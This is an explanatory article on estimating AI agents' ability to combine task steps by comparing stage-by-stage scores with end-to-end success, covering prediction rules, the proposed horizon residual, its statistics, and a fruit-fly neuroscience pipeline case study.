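# Estimating integration ability from the gap between component scores and end-to-end success

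## What the residual is and how it is calculated

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called the scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and a working loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Researchers can test an agent on one step of a task at a time, or give it the whole task and record whether it finishes. The results often disagree. An agent can pass tests of every step in a research project and still fail most of the time when it attempts the whole project.

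Some evaluators use the size of this disagreement to estimate integration, which is an agent's ability to combine steps into a finished piece of work. They use the step scores to predict how often the agent should finish, then compare that prediction with how often it does. The calculation is short, but it depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook, and the same scores can give a large or small shortfall under different assumptions.

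### A four-step example

In this invented example, an agent has to carry out a small machine-learning study by implementing a method in code, running the experiment, analysing the results and reporting them. The evaluators test each step separately many times, and each time they supply correct versions of all the earlier steps. For the analysis test, the agent receives result files from an experiment that somebody else ran properly. A step tested this way has a clean start. The agent's success rates are 0.90 for implementing, 0.80 for running, 0.85 for analysing and 0.90 for reporting. The evaluators then have the agent attempt the whole study many times, starting from an empty folder, and its success rate is 0.35.

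Each of the four step figures is a component score, which measures how often an agent succeeds at one step when evaluators test that step separately. End-to-end success, here 0.35, is how often the agent completes the whole task in one continuous run. Predicted success is the end-to-end rate calculated by applying a stated rule to the component scores. The residual is the gap between predicted and observed end-to-end success, expressed as a difference, a ratio, or the logarithm of that ratio, which the next section discusses.

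These figures depend on both the agent and the grader. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) counts the model, prompt, tools, memory and execution software as one system, because changing the scaffold changes the capability being tested. If evaluators used one scaffold for the component tests and another for the full study, the residual would reflect the difference in software as well as integration. Similarly, if the final grading were stricter than the component grading, the residual would partly reflect that difference.

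### How the prediction rule changes the residual

Three simple rules turn the example's component scores into a prediction, and they give quite different answers.

| Rule | Predicted success | Residual as a difference | Residual as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the four scores | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Weakest step | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| Average of the four scores | 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.5 |

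The choice of rule can even change the sign of the residual. An agent with the same component scores and an end-to-end success of 0.70 would be 0.15 above the product rule's prediction and 0.10 below the weakest-step rule's. An evaluator using the product rule would conclude that the agent is unusually good at combining steps, while one using the weakest-step rule would conclude that it lacks this skill.

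The product rule multiplies the component scores. Out of 100 full runs, 90 get past implementation. If 80% of those get through the experiment, 72 remain; 85% of 72 is about 61, and 90% of 61 is about 55. This works only if each component score also holds among the runs that reach that step, which is true if the outcomes of the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step carries no information about success at another. Independence is not strictly necessary. Peng and colleagues define each component rate as the chance of passing a step given that all earlier steps have succeeded, and the product of these rates is exactly the end-to-end success rate, by the chain rule of probability.

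The success rate from a clean start approximates this conditional rate but may not equal it. The agent's own correct code may be harder to build on than the evaluators' correct code. The runs that reach a late step also skew toward easy tasks, because the agent got through the early steps of those tasks more often.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a small example of how far wrong the product can go when the rates are unconditional. Let the outcomes of two steps both depend on the toss of one fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time and the product is 0.25, but the agent completes both in half of its runs. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still succeeds half the time and the product is still 0.25, but the agent never completes both. For any two steps with success rates p₁ and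 p₂, the chance of completing both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For implementing and running in the example this comes to 0.72 + 0.12ρ. With these particular rates ρ cannot go below about −0.17 or above about 0.67, so the chance of completing both steps lies somewhere from 0.70 to 0.80.

Differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to create such a correlation. Suppose a test set has an easy task and a hard task, each with two steps. An agent always succeeds at both steps of the easy task and succeeds at each step of the hard one 60% of the time. Averaged over the tasks, each step has a score of 0.80, and the product of these averages is 0.64. But the agent always completes the easy task and completes the hard one 36% of the time, so its average end-to-end success rate is 0.68. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend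 multiplying within each task before averaging across tasks. An evaluator who has only the average score for each step cannot do this.

In practice, the dependence between steps seems mostly to help the agent. Lin and colleagues tested two models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands. For both models, the product of the step success rates understated how often the agent got through beyond the first few steps. Their evidence from chains of questions was much weaker, as only one of four conditions showed a small positive correlation.

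*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs involving requests to web services. On the 20-job chains, the product rule predicted 41.4% success, but the agents achieved 74.4%. (Both figures exclude two families of chains whose 20-job versions no model passed.) Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model that handles the early jobs in a given environment tends to handle the later ones too, so its failures cluster. The grader also checks only the last job and the earlier jobs it depends on, so a run can pass without completing every job counted in the product. I give the second reason considerable weight, because a product that includes steps the full task does not require is bound to be too low.

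When success on one step makes success on the others more likely, observed end-to-end success is higher than the product of the component scores, so positive dependence cannot explain a large shortfall below that product.

The rule also fails when an agent recovers from an error. An agent may fail a step by writing buggy code, then discover the bug during the analysis, fix it, and still complete the study. A step can also be easier or harder inside a longer run than on its own. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) poses two problems to a model in a single run. Its product comparison depends on two conditions: the model must solve each problem as often in the combined run as it does alone, and its success on one must be independent of its success on the other. Taking the two problems from different subjects does not guarantee either condition.

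The weakest-step rule assumes that failures overlap completely, which is the most favourable case possible for end-to-end success. In the example, every run that would fail at implementing, analysing or reporting must be among the 20 in 100 that fail at running the experiment.

The average assumes that strength at one step makes up for weakness at another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises the same assumption in averages of a model's scores across ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average of 58% but a geometric mean of 16%, because some of its domain scores were very low and high scores make up for low ones less in a geometric mean. An average can be a reasonable summary of a profile, but it makes no sense as a prediction of end-to-end success when every step is necessary, because an agent that completes one step in only 80% of runs cannot complete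 all four in 86%.

### The limits that hold without independence

Evaluators can avoid choosing between these rules by calculating the lowest and highest end-to-end success rates consistent with the component scores. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

If each step succeeds exactly as often in 100 full runs as it does alone, implementing fails in 10 runs, running the experiment in 20, analysing in 15 and reporting in 10, for a total of 55 failures. At worst, each failure occurs in a different run, so 55 runs fail and 45 succeed. At best, all the failures occur within the 20 runs where the experiment fails, so 80 succeed. End-to-end success must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.80, however the outcomes depend on each other. In general, the upper limit is the lowest component score, and the lower limit is the sum of the scores minus (n − 1), where n is the number of steps (here 3.45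 − 3), or zero if that is negative.

The observed success rate of 0.35 lies below the range. If all five rates are accurate, the component scores leave at least 10 of the 65 failures per 100 runs unexplained. Either some step got worse in the full run, or the study has a requirement that no component test covered.

If each step succeeds at its clean-start rate whenever the earlier steps are right, on the same mix of tasks, end-to-end success cannot fall below 0.45. For it to be lower, at least one step must succeed less often than that even when the earlier steps are right, for example because the agent's working code is awkward to build on or because a long record of earlier work distracts it. Early mistakes that ruin later steps are not enough to explain the result, because a run with a faulty implementation already counts as a failure whether or not its analysis is also bad.

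The bounds do not show which of the four steps, if any, is at fault. Under the product rule, the end-to-end rate would be 0.35 if the success rate for analysing fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and nothing else changed. It would also be 0.35 if each of the four success rates fell by about a tenth of its value, or if the four rates stayed the same and the agent met a fifth, untested requirement only 64% of the time.

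The definition of success at a step also matters. Suppose the code passes its test but saves the results in a form that the agent cannot later analyse. If each step is judged by its local goal, the implementation succeeded and the analysis failed. Lin and colleagues describe an alternative in which a step counts as successful only if the run can still end well, which would move the failure back to the implementation. But evaluators can rarely observe during a run whether it can still end well.

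The bounds are also of little use for long tasks. In APIFlow-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 94.9% on single jobs. For 20 jobs at that rate, the lower bound is zero, so no result could fall below the range. In a short task, a modest shortfall against the product rule may need no special explanation. In the four-step example, a result of 0.50 is 0.05 below the prediction but well inside the bounds.

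### Three readings of the shortfall

A shortfall may occur because the agent has too little of a separate ability to combine steps, because the component tests measured its general capability imperfectly, or because of noise or faulty measurement. The explanation matters to forecasters of automated research. If integration is a separate ability that improves slowly, rising step scores will make whole-project automation look closer than it is. If one of the other explanations is right, a forecast that adds a delay for integration may be correcting for a weakness in the tests.

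A separate integration ability would be a latent factor, an unobserved trait that researchers infer from how scores on several tests vary together. One residual from one study is weak evidence for such a trait. If integration is a separate ability, an agent with a large residual in research tasks should also have a large one in other domains, such as software repair, and the pattern should remain after controlling for general capability (a later section describes the statistical test). General capability is itself a single latent factor that accounts for much of the variation between models across benchmarks.

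The residual can include differences in component skill when component tests are too easy. Two agents may both score about 0.90 on a short coding test although one is a much better programmer. In a full study, the better programmer finishes more often, so the other agent has a larger residual, which looks like a failure of integration. Component scores in APIFlow-Bench are similarly bunched, with 18 of its 19 models scoring between 88% and 97% on single jobs. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 19.8 percentage points on single jobs to 29.1 on chains of 20, but it did not grow on a log-odds scale, which spreads out scores near 100%.

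In statistics, a score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. If component scores have low reliability, subtracting a prediction based on them removes only part of the general capability they were supposed to capture.

Noise can produce a shortfall even when there is no difference in ability. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, tasks on which an agent has the same chance of success can show different pass rates after a limited number of attempts. If the 0.35 in the example came from 7 successes in 20 runs, an agent with a true rate of 0.45 would score that low about a quarter of the time, so the apparent breach of the lower limit would be very weak evidence of a real shortfall. If it came from 70 successes in 200 runs, the same agent would score that low less than 1%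 of the time. Both calculations treat the component scores as exact, although those scores always contain some error.

More runs do not correct a grader's errors. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a second judge disagreed with hand-written test programs on 1.4% of results and with tests inherited from existing software projects on 32.4%. In the four-step example, if the final grader rejected a little over a third of sound studies, a true success rate of 0.55 would be observed as 0.35.

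Mismatches between the instruction and the grader are harder to diagnose. Wan and colleagues found 18 combinations of environment and chain length that none of their 19 models ever passed. In each, the grader checked intermediate steps that the instruction did not mention. The tasks were possible, since a reference solution passed. They leave open whether the unstated requirements or the models' limits caused the failures.

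An omitted requirement like this could be evidence of either a measurement fault or a separate ability, depending on how widely it recurs. If it is specific to one task, such as handling an unusual file format, the component tests were incomplete. If many tasks share a requirement, such as remembering why an earlier decision was made, and some agents consistently meet it while others of equal general capability do not, it begins to look like the ability the residual is supposed to measure.

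## The horizon residual, a 2026 proposal for measuring the shortfall

In July 2026, Peng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent proposed a procedure for measuring the shortfall and named the result the horizon residual. A task's horizon is its length, which researchers count in steps, stages or working time. Their position paper illustrates the method with invented numbers and contains no experiment.

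More steps mean more chances to fail, so an agent's success rate would fall on longer tasks even if it performed every step equally well. The 2026 proposal therefore challenges the common conclusion that agents do worse on longer tasks because of something about long work itself, such as a cluttered record of earlier steps or a forgotten goal. Evaluators need to know how much decline to expect from the extra steps alone before they call any part of the result a failure to combine steps.

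### The constant-rate model

The simplest estimate of the ordinary decline assumes that an agent succeeds at every step with the same probability p, that the outcomes are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a failed step. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. In an example from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. Its success rate falls below one half at 14 steps, compared with 69 steps for an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps. Success first falls below a threshold s at about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, rounded up.

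The rate p depends on how much checking the agent can do. Suppose a checker flags a wrong step with probability c and the agent then fixes it with probability r. The checker also flags a correct step with probability f, and the needless correction breaks that step with probability b. The effective success rate per step becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

If p is 0.95 and the agent catches and fixes 60% of its errors without false alarms, p′ is 0.98, and success on ten steps rises from 60% to 82%. If needless corrections also break 3% of the correct steps, p′ drops back to about 0.95 and almost all the gain disappears. Evaluators who allow this checking in single-step tests but not in the full run will overestimate success on the full run.

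The model also needs a step count that does not depend on the agent's mistakes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, use the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. At a success rate of 99% per step, the model predicts 82% success for 20 steps and 45% for 80, so counting the agent's actual actions would build the agent's failures into the prediction.

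Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, fitted the constant-rate model to ten coding agents. The agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests for changes to real software projects, building each change on the code their earlier work had left. For each agent, Cuadron and Gupta estimated a single failure rate per request and used it to calculate the share of chains that should finish without a failure. The predicted shares were too high by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the predicted share was 56.8% and the observed share was 55.7%.

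This is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it looks, because the failure rates came from the same chains used to test the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 3.3% of requests in the first quarter of a chain and 6.7% in the last quarter, counting only chains with no earlier failure, yet the constant-rate model still came within 2.9 points of the observed share. The calculation also doesn't show whether tests of single requests would have predicted the result.

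A steep drop between one stage and the whole task can come from ordinary failure rates at each stage. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents built a software feature in several stages. They passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and the whole sequence in 28.5%. They failed the first stage in 37.3% of runs, and about a third of the runs that reached the second stage failed there (20.7% of all runs). These figures give no evidence that the second stage was harder because the agents were building on their own code, although the runs that reached it probably came from easier tasks, which could hide such an effect.

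### The procedure and the formula

Peng and colleagues propose replacing the single rate p with a measured rate for each stage. The procedure runs in this order:

1. Evaluators declare the stages of the task. Each stage has an acceptance condition that a test can check, such as a data model that supports a new field. A fixed number of turns or commands would not do.
2. They test the agent on each stage from a checkpoint, which is a prepared starting point. It fixes the state of the files, the history the agent can see, what the agent learns about the stage's goal, and its budget. The agent and its scaffold stay the same throughout. Its success rate at stage i is qᵢ.
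3. They multiply these rates to get predicted success. They do this before the full runs, so that they cannot pick a convenient rule after seeing the outcome.
4. They have the agent attempt the whole task many times without interruption, and record how often it succeeds.

The horizon residual, which Peng and colleagues write as Γ, is the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by observed success:

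P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

A positive Γ means the agent succeeds less often in full runs than its stage scores predict. If Γ is 0.69, it succeeds half as often as predicted. If Γ is zero, the result matches the prediction. A negative Γ means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it notices and corrects errors that count as final in the stage tests.

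In the paper's main example, an agent has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when started from a checkpoint. Its predicted success rate on all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. Compounding explains the fall from 80% on one repair to 41% on four, but not the further fall to 10%.

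A residual near zero can hide large errors that cancel out. In APIFlow-Bench, the test of linked web-service jobs described earlier, the product rule predicted the success rate on chains of two jobs almost exactly, at about 84%. Wan and colleagues note that large discrepancies in individual simulated environments cancelled out in that average. On chains of 20 jobs, the agents did far better than the product rule predicted, and Γ comes to −0.59.

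### Locating the shortfall within the task

If evaluators also apply the acceptance conditions during the full runs, they can divide Γ among the stages. Let rᵢ be the success rate at stage i among the full runs that have passed every earlier stage. The product of these rates is exactly the observed end-to-end rate, so

Γ = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ).

*I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent finds its way out of one building and into another, breaks down observed success in the same way. But if no run reaches a stage, that stage's rate and its term in the sum are undefined.

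For the four repairs, Peng and colleagues suppose terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which give full-run success rates of about 0.65, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.72, compared with 0.80 from every checkpoint. The third repair has the largest term, so they would investigate it first. But the later rates rest on few observations. Of 30 full runs, about 20 would get past the first repair, 10 past the second and 4 past the third, leaving about four runs to estimate the rate for the fourth.

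The problem at the third repair may also have started in an earlier repair that passed its own test. Cuadron and Gupta describe a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to extend code it had written for request 8. The project's history showed that the code was a recent addition, so the model treated it as having no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned it. The redesign broke two tests for request 8. A stage-wise breakdown would assign this failure to the later request, although a note left at request 8 might have prevented it.

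Peng and colleagues list failure to recover from an early mistake as one possible reason for the drop from 41% to 10%. This cannot explain the drop on a fixed path, because the product rule already counts every run with a failed stage as a failure. Poor recovery could contribute only if the agent recovered from errors in the stage tests but not in the full run.

To find what causes the shortfall, Peng and colleagues would change one condition at a time, for example by clearing the agent's history at intervals while leaving its files alone. They would calculate a separate prediction for each version. Comparing runs that happen to differ gives much weaker evidence. They cite SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks, where agents passed none of the 71 runs in which the software compressed the history partway through and 8.9% of the others. A difference that large is unlikely to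 be due to chance, but compression may have occurred more often in runs that were already going badly.

### How many runs a useful estimate takes

Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of Γ. If evaluators test stage i in mᵢ trials and carry out m₀ full runs, and all the trials are independent, then

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed).

Each of the four stages, with 30 trials of its repair, adds 0.2/(30 × 0.8), or 0.0083, to the variance, for a total of 0.033. Thirty full runs at a success rate of 10% add 0.9/(30 × 0.1), or 0.30. The variance is then 0.33 and the standard error about 0.58. The 95% interval for Γ runs from about 0.3 to 2.5, so the agent might succeed anywhere from three quarters to one thirteenth as often as predicted.

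Nine tenths of this variance comes from the full runs. Ten times as many stage trials would reduce the standard error only from 0.58 to 0.55, while ten times as many full runs would reduce it to 0.25. This is a problem for research tasks, where full runs are the expensive part. Even 300 attempts at a whole study would leave an interval from about 0.9 to 1.9.

Evaluators usually run the same tasks several times, so their trials are rarely independent. Peng and colleagues warn that the formula then understates the variance. This can happen because stage scores from the same tasks move together and the prediction adds their logarithms. Repeated runs of one task also carry less information than single runs of many tasks. Peng and colleagues instead cite the tendency of stage scores and full-run scores to rise and fall together, but this reduces the variance, because Γ is the difference between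 two logarithms and a difference varies less when its two parts move together.

To handle all of these effects, they recommend that evaluators repeatedly draw whole tasks at random from their test set, with replacement, recalculate Γ each time, and see how widely the results spread. Wan and colleagues ran each model five times on 20-job chains in each of 11 simulated environments, and found that treating a model's 55 runs as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 72.7% of its runs, with a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%.

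Γ is useless when success rates are close to zero. With 30 full runs and a true success rate of 10%, there is a 4% chance that no run succeeds, in which case Γ is infinite. Even when some runs succeed, one success more or less changes Γ substantially. Three successes in 30 give a Γ of 1.41, two give 1.82 and one gives 2.51. In FeatureArc, only two runs completed a task with five or more stages, a rate of 1.5%. Even if evaluators knew the predicted rate for those tasks exactly, the ratio of predicted to observed success would be uncertain by a factor of about four in each direction.

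A shortfall is hard to detect when the prediction is low. If the product rule predicts 1% success, an agent that matches the prediction will still fail 30 times in a row about three quarters of the time, so such a run is no evidence of a shortfall. Peng and colleagues advise evaluators to choose tasks that keep the prediction away from zero and to decide in advance how to handle stages that the agent never passes.

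*Planner-as-Router* (2026) avoids infinite values by dividing the observed failure rate by the predicted one. For the four repairs, this gives 0.90/0.59, or about 1.5. If no run succeeds, the ratio rises only to 1.7, so it hardly distinguishes an agent that finishes one run in ten from one that never finishes.

### Three baselines

The right way to predict end-to-end success from stage scores depends on how the stages fit together. The product baseline suits checkpoints along a single path that a real run could follow. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a condition under which the product is a guaranteed minimum. If the agent passes each repair at least 80% of the time from every correct starting state, it must complete all four at least about 41% of the time. An average over a few prepared starting states doesn't guarantee this minimum, because the agent's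 own correct work may lead it to states from which it succeeds less often.

The oracle-scaffolded baseline multiplies success rates measured from clean states that evaluators chose separately, often from a reference solution. A single run might not pass through all of these states. If the agent stores dates in one format and the next checkpoint uses another, the agent's work would never lead to that checkpoint, even though both solutions are valid. The prediction then depends on such differences not mattering.

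In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, agents did only slightly worse at the next request when they started from their own code, which tests had confirmed was correct, than when they started from the developers' code. The average difference was one percentage point. But small differences add up over a long chain. Lowering the per-request success rate from 95% to 94% reduces predicted success over 20 requests from 36% to 29%.

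When a task branches, or an agent can retry and recover, Peng and colleagues recommend a checkpoint simulator. Evaluators estimate how often the agent moves from each state to every other state, including from a broken program back to a working one, and then calculate how often complete runs would succeed. Suppose the agent in the four-repair example goes back and fixes half of its failed repairs. Each repair then succeeds in the end 90% of the time, and predicted success is 0.66 instead of 0.41. If the observed rate is 0.50, the product baseline gives a Γ of −0.20, so the agent seems to do better than its component skills predict, while the simulator gives a Γ of 0.27, so it seems to do worse.

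### What the checkpoint supplies

For each checkpoint, evaluators have to choose a starting state. They can replace everything with a reference version or repair only the agent's earlier mistakes, as the software benchmark ChainSWE does. They also have to decide what history the agent can see, which goals to reveal and what budget to set, and each of these choices can change Γ substantially.

An experiment in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) shows how much the visible history can affect Γ. After training on four-step tasks, a small language model performed them perfectly but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks. The researchers also tested it one step at a time, restoring the correct earlier steps before each test. On eight-step tasks, its accuracy after the fourth step was 68.8%. Assuming no mistakes in the first four steps, the product rule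 predicts a success rate of 0.688⁴, or 22%, so Γ is close to zero. If the evaluators had instead divided each task into two ordinary four-step tasks, they would have predicted nearly 100% success and found a Γ of about 1.4. When the checkpoints contain long correct histories, the prediction falls along with the result, so Γ no longer measures the decline that comes with length.

Revealing the stage goals tends to increase Γ. An agent told at a checkpoint to update a particular interface doesn't have to discover that the interface needs updating, as it would in a full run. Its stage score therefore overpredicts its performance in a full run, and an apparent failure to combine steps may be a failure to work out what the steps are. Peng and colleagues recommend testing agents both with the stage goals and with only the overall goal.

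Budgets have a similar effect. If the agent had two independent attempts at each repair in the stage tests, its success rate per repair would rise from 80% to 96%, and the predicted success rate for all four repairs would rise to 85%. If the full run allowed no second attempts and its success rate were still 10%, Γ would be 2.14 instead of 1.41.

### Sensitivity to the chosen stages

The evaluators also decide where one stage ends and the next begins. Any interference between two repairs lowers the observed rate, but it also lowers the stage scores if the evaluators test both repairs together. If they divide the four repairs into two pairs and the agent completes each pair half the time, predicted success is 0.25. If they treat the whole task as one stage, the stage test is the same as the full run and Γ is zero by definition.

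| How evaluators test the four repairs | Predicted success | Γ if observed success is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, two attempts at each | 0.85 | 2.14 |
| Simulator, half of the failed repairs fixed later | 0.66 | 1.88 |
| Four stages, one attempt at each | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| Two stages of two repairs each | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| One stage containing the whole task | 0.10 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues accept that Γ describes an evaluation protocol, not a fixed property of a model or a task. As a safeguard, they propose choosing in advance several reasonable ways to divide the task, calculating Γ for each, and drawing a conclusion only if the sign is always the same. Otherwise the evaluators report the range. The results in the table pass this test. The agent falls short of its stage scores in every row except the single-stage version, which can only give zero, though the largest shortfall is more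 than twice the smallest.

This rule supports the modest claim that a shortfall exists. It is much less useful for ranking agents by how well they combine steps, because a ranking depends on the size of Γ. Two agents could both have a positive Γ under every division of the task, and their ranking could still change from one division to another. The rule also depends on who decides which divisions are reasonable. Peng and colleagues suggest that experts in the field write or review the divisions.

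They also propose that evaluators report two features of a task that a step count combines. Work exposure is the number of required stages, and dependency depth is the length of the longest chain in which each stage needs the one before. A hundred independent renamings have high exposure but little depth. If the shortfall comes from combining work, it should be larger in deep tasks than in shallow ones with the same number of stages and the same stage scores. But depth is also open to interpretation. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, where the maximum is 19, the median depth is 6 if a dependent request is one that uses code another introduced, and 18 if changing the same file is enough.

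### Partial attempts since July 2026

Peng and colleagues reviewed nine studies and found none with all six elements of their procedure: matched stage tests, a prediction calculated from them, full runs, compatible checkpoints, an experiment that changes a suspected cause, and a check that the result holds under other protocols. All nine had full runs, at least in part, but only one had a prediction from stage rates, and it was partial. SWE-Milestone, for example, tested software tasks both separately and continuously but did not combine the separate scores into a prediction. None of the nine checked other protocols. Peng and colleagues write that if somebody found a study with all six elements, they would claim only that the procedure should become standard.

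As of November 2026, no published study appears to have done so, although several report some of the necessary data. The table gives the values of Γ calculated from their published rates.

| Study and task | Predicted success | Observed success | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 20 linked web-service jobs | 0.41 | 0.74 | −0.59 |
| *Planner-as-Router*, steps shared among cheap and expensive models | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
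| *Planner-as-Router*, the most capable models only | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, four steps, untrained model | 0.03 | 0.10 | −1.12 |

The values differ in sign, and none is a sound estimate of integration. Wan and colleagues made the most careful prediction, calculated separately for each model and environment, but their full runs did not have to pass every stage. *Planner-as-Router* describes its comparison as a preliminary probe, with stage scores from a pilot of 21 tasks. Its figures also imply that sharing steps with cheaper models should nearly double the success of the most capable ones, so I doubt that the two predictions are comparable. The prediction in the last row assumes a constant rate per step and is close to zero. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), which a later section covers, tests steps separately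 in mathematics.

Cuadron and Gupta, who cite Peng and colleagues, went furthest in changing suspected causes. They gave agents the next request after a mistake that nobody had pointed out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed that next request 21.8% of the time, compared with 3.8% after verified work. But the requests that followed mistakes were harder. Starting from the developers' own code, the same model still failed 13.1% of them, so about half of the 18-point gap came from the difficulty or selection of the requests. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed 5.6% of such requests from the developers' code and 25.0% after a mistake, so the mistake itself accounted for the whole gap. When the researchers told agents only that a request had failed and allowed one repair, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%.

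Their study also shows why the raw decline can mislead. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time and 51% of chains, but the constant-rate model predicts that they would complete only 36% of chains. Γ is therefore about −0.35. If a chain counts only when no request failed and no earlier test broke along the way, the agents completed 39% of chains and Γ is about −0.1. These values are rough, because the prediction multiplies a pooled average and the 95% comes from selected requests, but they give no sign of a shortfall beyond ordinary compounding.

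Peng and colleagues say their position would be much weaker if, across several families of benchmarks, the residual added nothing to direct comparisons between clean and inherited states. In this benchmark, the direct comparison showed that undetected mistakes damage later work, but an evaluator who looked only at Γ would have had no reason to investigate.

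## A neuroscience pipeline tested stage by stage and as a whole

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a real research analysis, first one stage at a time and then all at once. The comparison resembles the invented four-step study, but it has seven stages, and its pass marks come from scientists' own solutions to the same problems.

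The researchers, from Cornell University and the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, took the analysis from fruit fly experiments that used optogenetics, a technique for changing the activity of chosen neurons with light. The analysis compares ten genetic lines of fly with a control group. It starts with videos of about ten flies walking in a circular arena and ends with statistical tests of whether the light changes how long the flies' feet stay on the ground.

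### Seven stages and their pass marks

1. Body tracking finds every fly in each video frame and keeps track of which fly is which.
2. Registration locates the edge of the arena and converts the flies' positions from pixels to millimetres.
3. Keypoint tracking trains a model to find 21 points on a fly's body, including the tips of its legs.
4. Feature computation calculates 16 measures of movement from written definitions.
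5. Behaviour classification trains a model to recognise when a fly is walking.
6. Gait segmentation divides each leg's movement into periods on the ground and periods in the air.
7. Statistical comparison tests whether the light affects slow and fast walking in each genetic line.

Horstmann and colleagues estimate that an expert would need hours to build the last stage and days to months to build either tracking stage.

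Each single-stage test gave agents correct inputs, which for gait segmentation were leg positions and walking labels. Agents wrote a program or trained a model using a small sample of the data, usually three experiments. The researchers then ran the result on a much larger set, usually 44 experiments, so a solution that worked only on the sample would fail.

To pass body tracking, an agent's program had to be at least as accurate as Ctrax, an established fly tracker, in 95% of the videos. A keypoint model's errors could be up to 1.5 times as large as those of the scientists' model, and a walking classifier had to be at least 95% as accurate as theirs. Registration had no labelled answers, so the output had to fall within set distances of the scientists' output. The last stage required 60 true-or-false calls about statistical significance (ten lines, two walking speeds and three thresholds).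 A single wrong call meant failure unless the underlying p-value was within 10% of the scientists' value.

These tolerances are judgement calls, but when the researchers doubled all of them, 92% of the 96 trials kept the same pass or fail result.

### Two versions of the full task

Agents received one of two prompts for the full task. The minimal prompt described the data and the final statistical result, and the agents had to work out the stages in between. The maximal prompt described every stage, with its inputs, output format and success criteria, in much the same words as the single-stage prompts.

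The maximal version is the better match for the single-stage tests, because agents then know the stage goals in both settings.

Horstmann and colleagues tested four combinations of model and scaffold on the individual stages: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding scaffold), GPT-5.4 in Codex (OpenAI's equivalent), and each of the two models in Terminus-2, a scaffold that does not let models view images. Only the Claude Code and Codex combinations attempted the full pipeline. Every combination had three trials at each task.

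The table gives the number of passes out of three. The full-run columns are for the maximal prompt.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, full run | Codex, alone | Codex, full run | Terminus-2 with Opus 4.6, alone | Terminus-2 with GPT-5.4, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
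| Feature computation | 3 | 0* | 3 | 1* | 2 | 2 |
| Behaviour classification | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Gait segmentation | 0 | 0* | 0 | 0* | 2 | 0 |
| Statistical comparison | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

*The researchers could grade these stages only after replacing the agent's body tracking with correct results.

The agents passed 48 of the 84 single-stage trials. None of the 12 full runs, six under each prompt, produced a correct final result.

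### Why the whole pipeline has no residual

Body tracking alone is enough to explain the second figure. No agent passed that stage in 12 separate attempts, so the product rule predicts zero success for the whole pipeline, whatever the other scores are. Observed success was also zero, so the horizon residual would be the logarithm of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Even an agent that combined steps perfectly would have produced the same result, so the two figures are not evidence of a large failure to combine steps.

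A true pass rate slightly above zero would not help much. If an agent passed body tracking 5% of the time and never failed at anything else, there would still be an 86% chance that all three of its runs under the maximal prompt would fail. This is the kind of task that Peng and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid.

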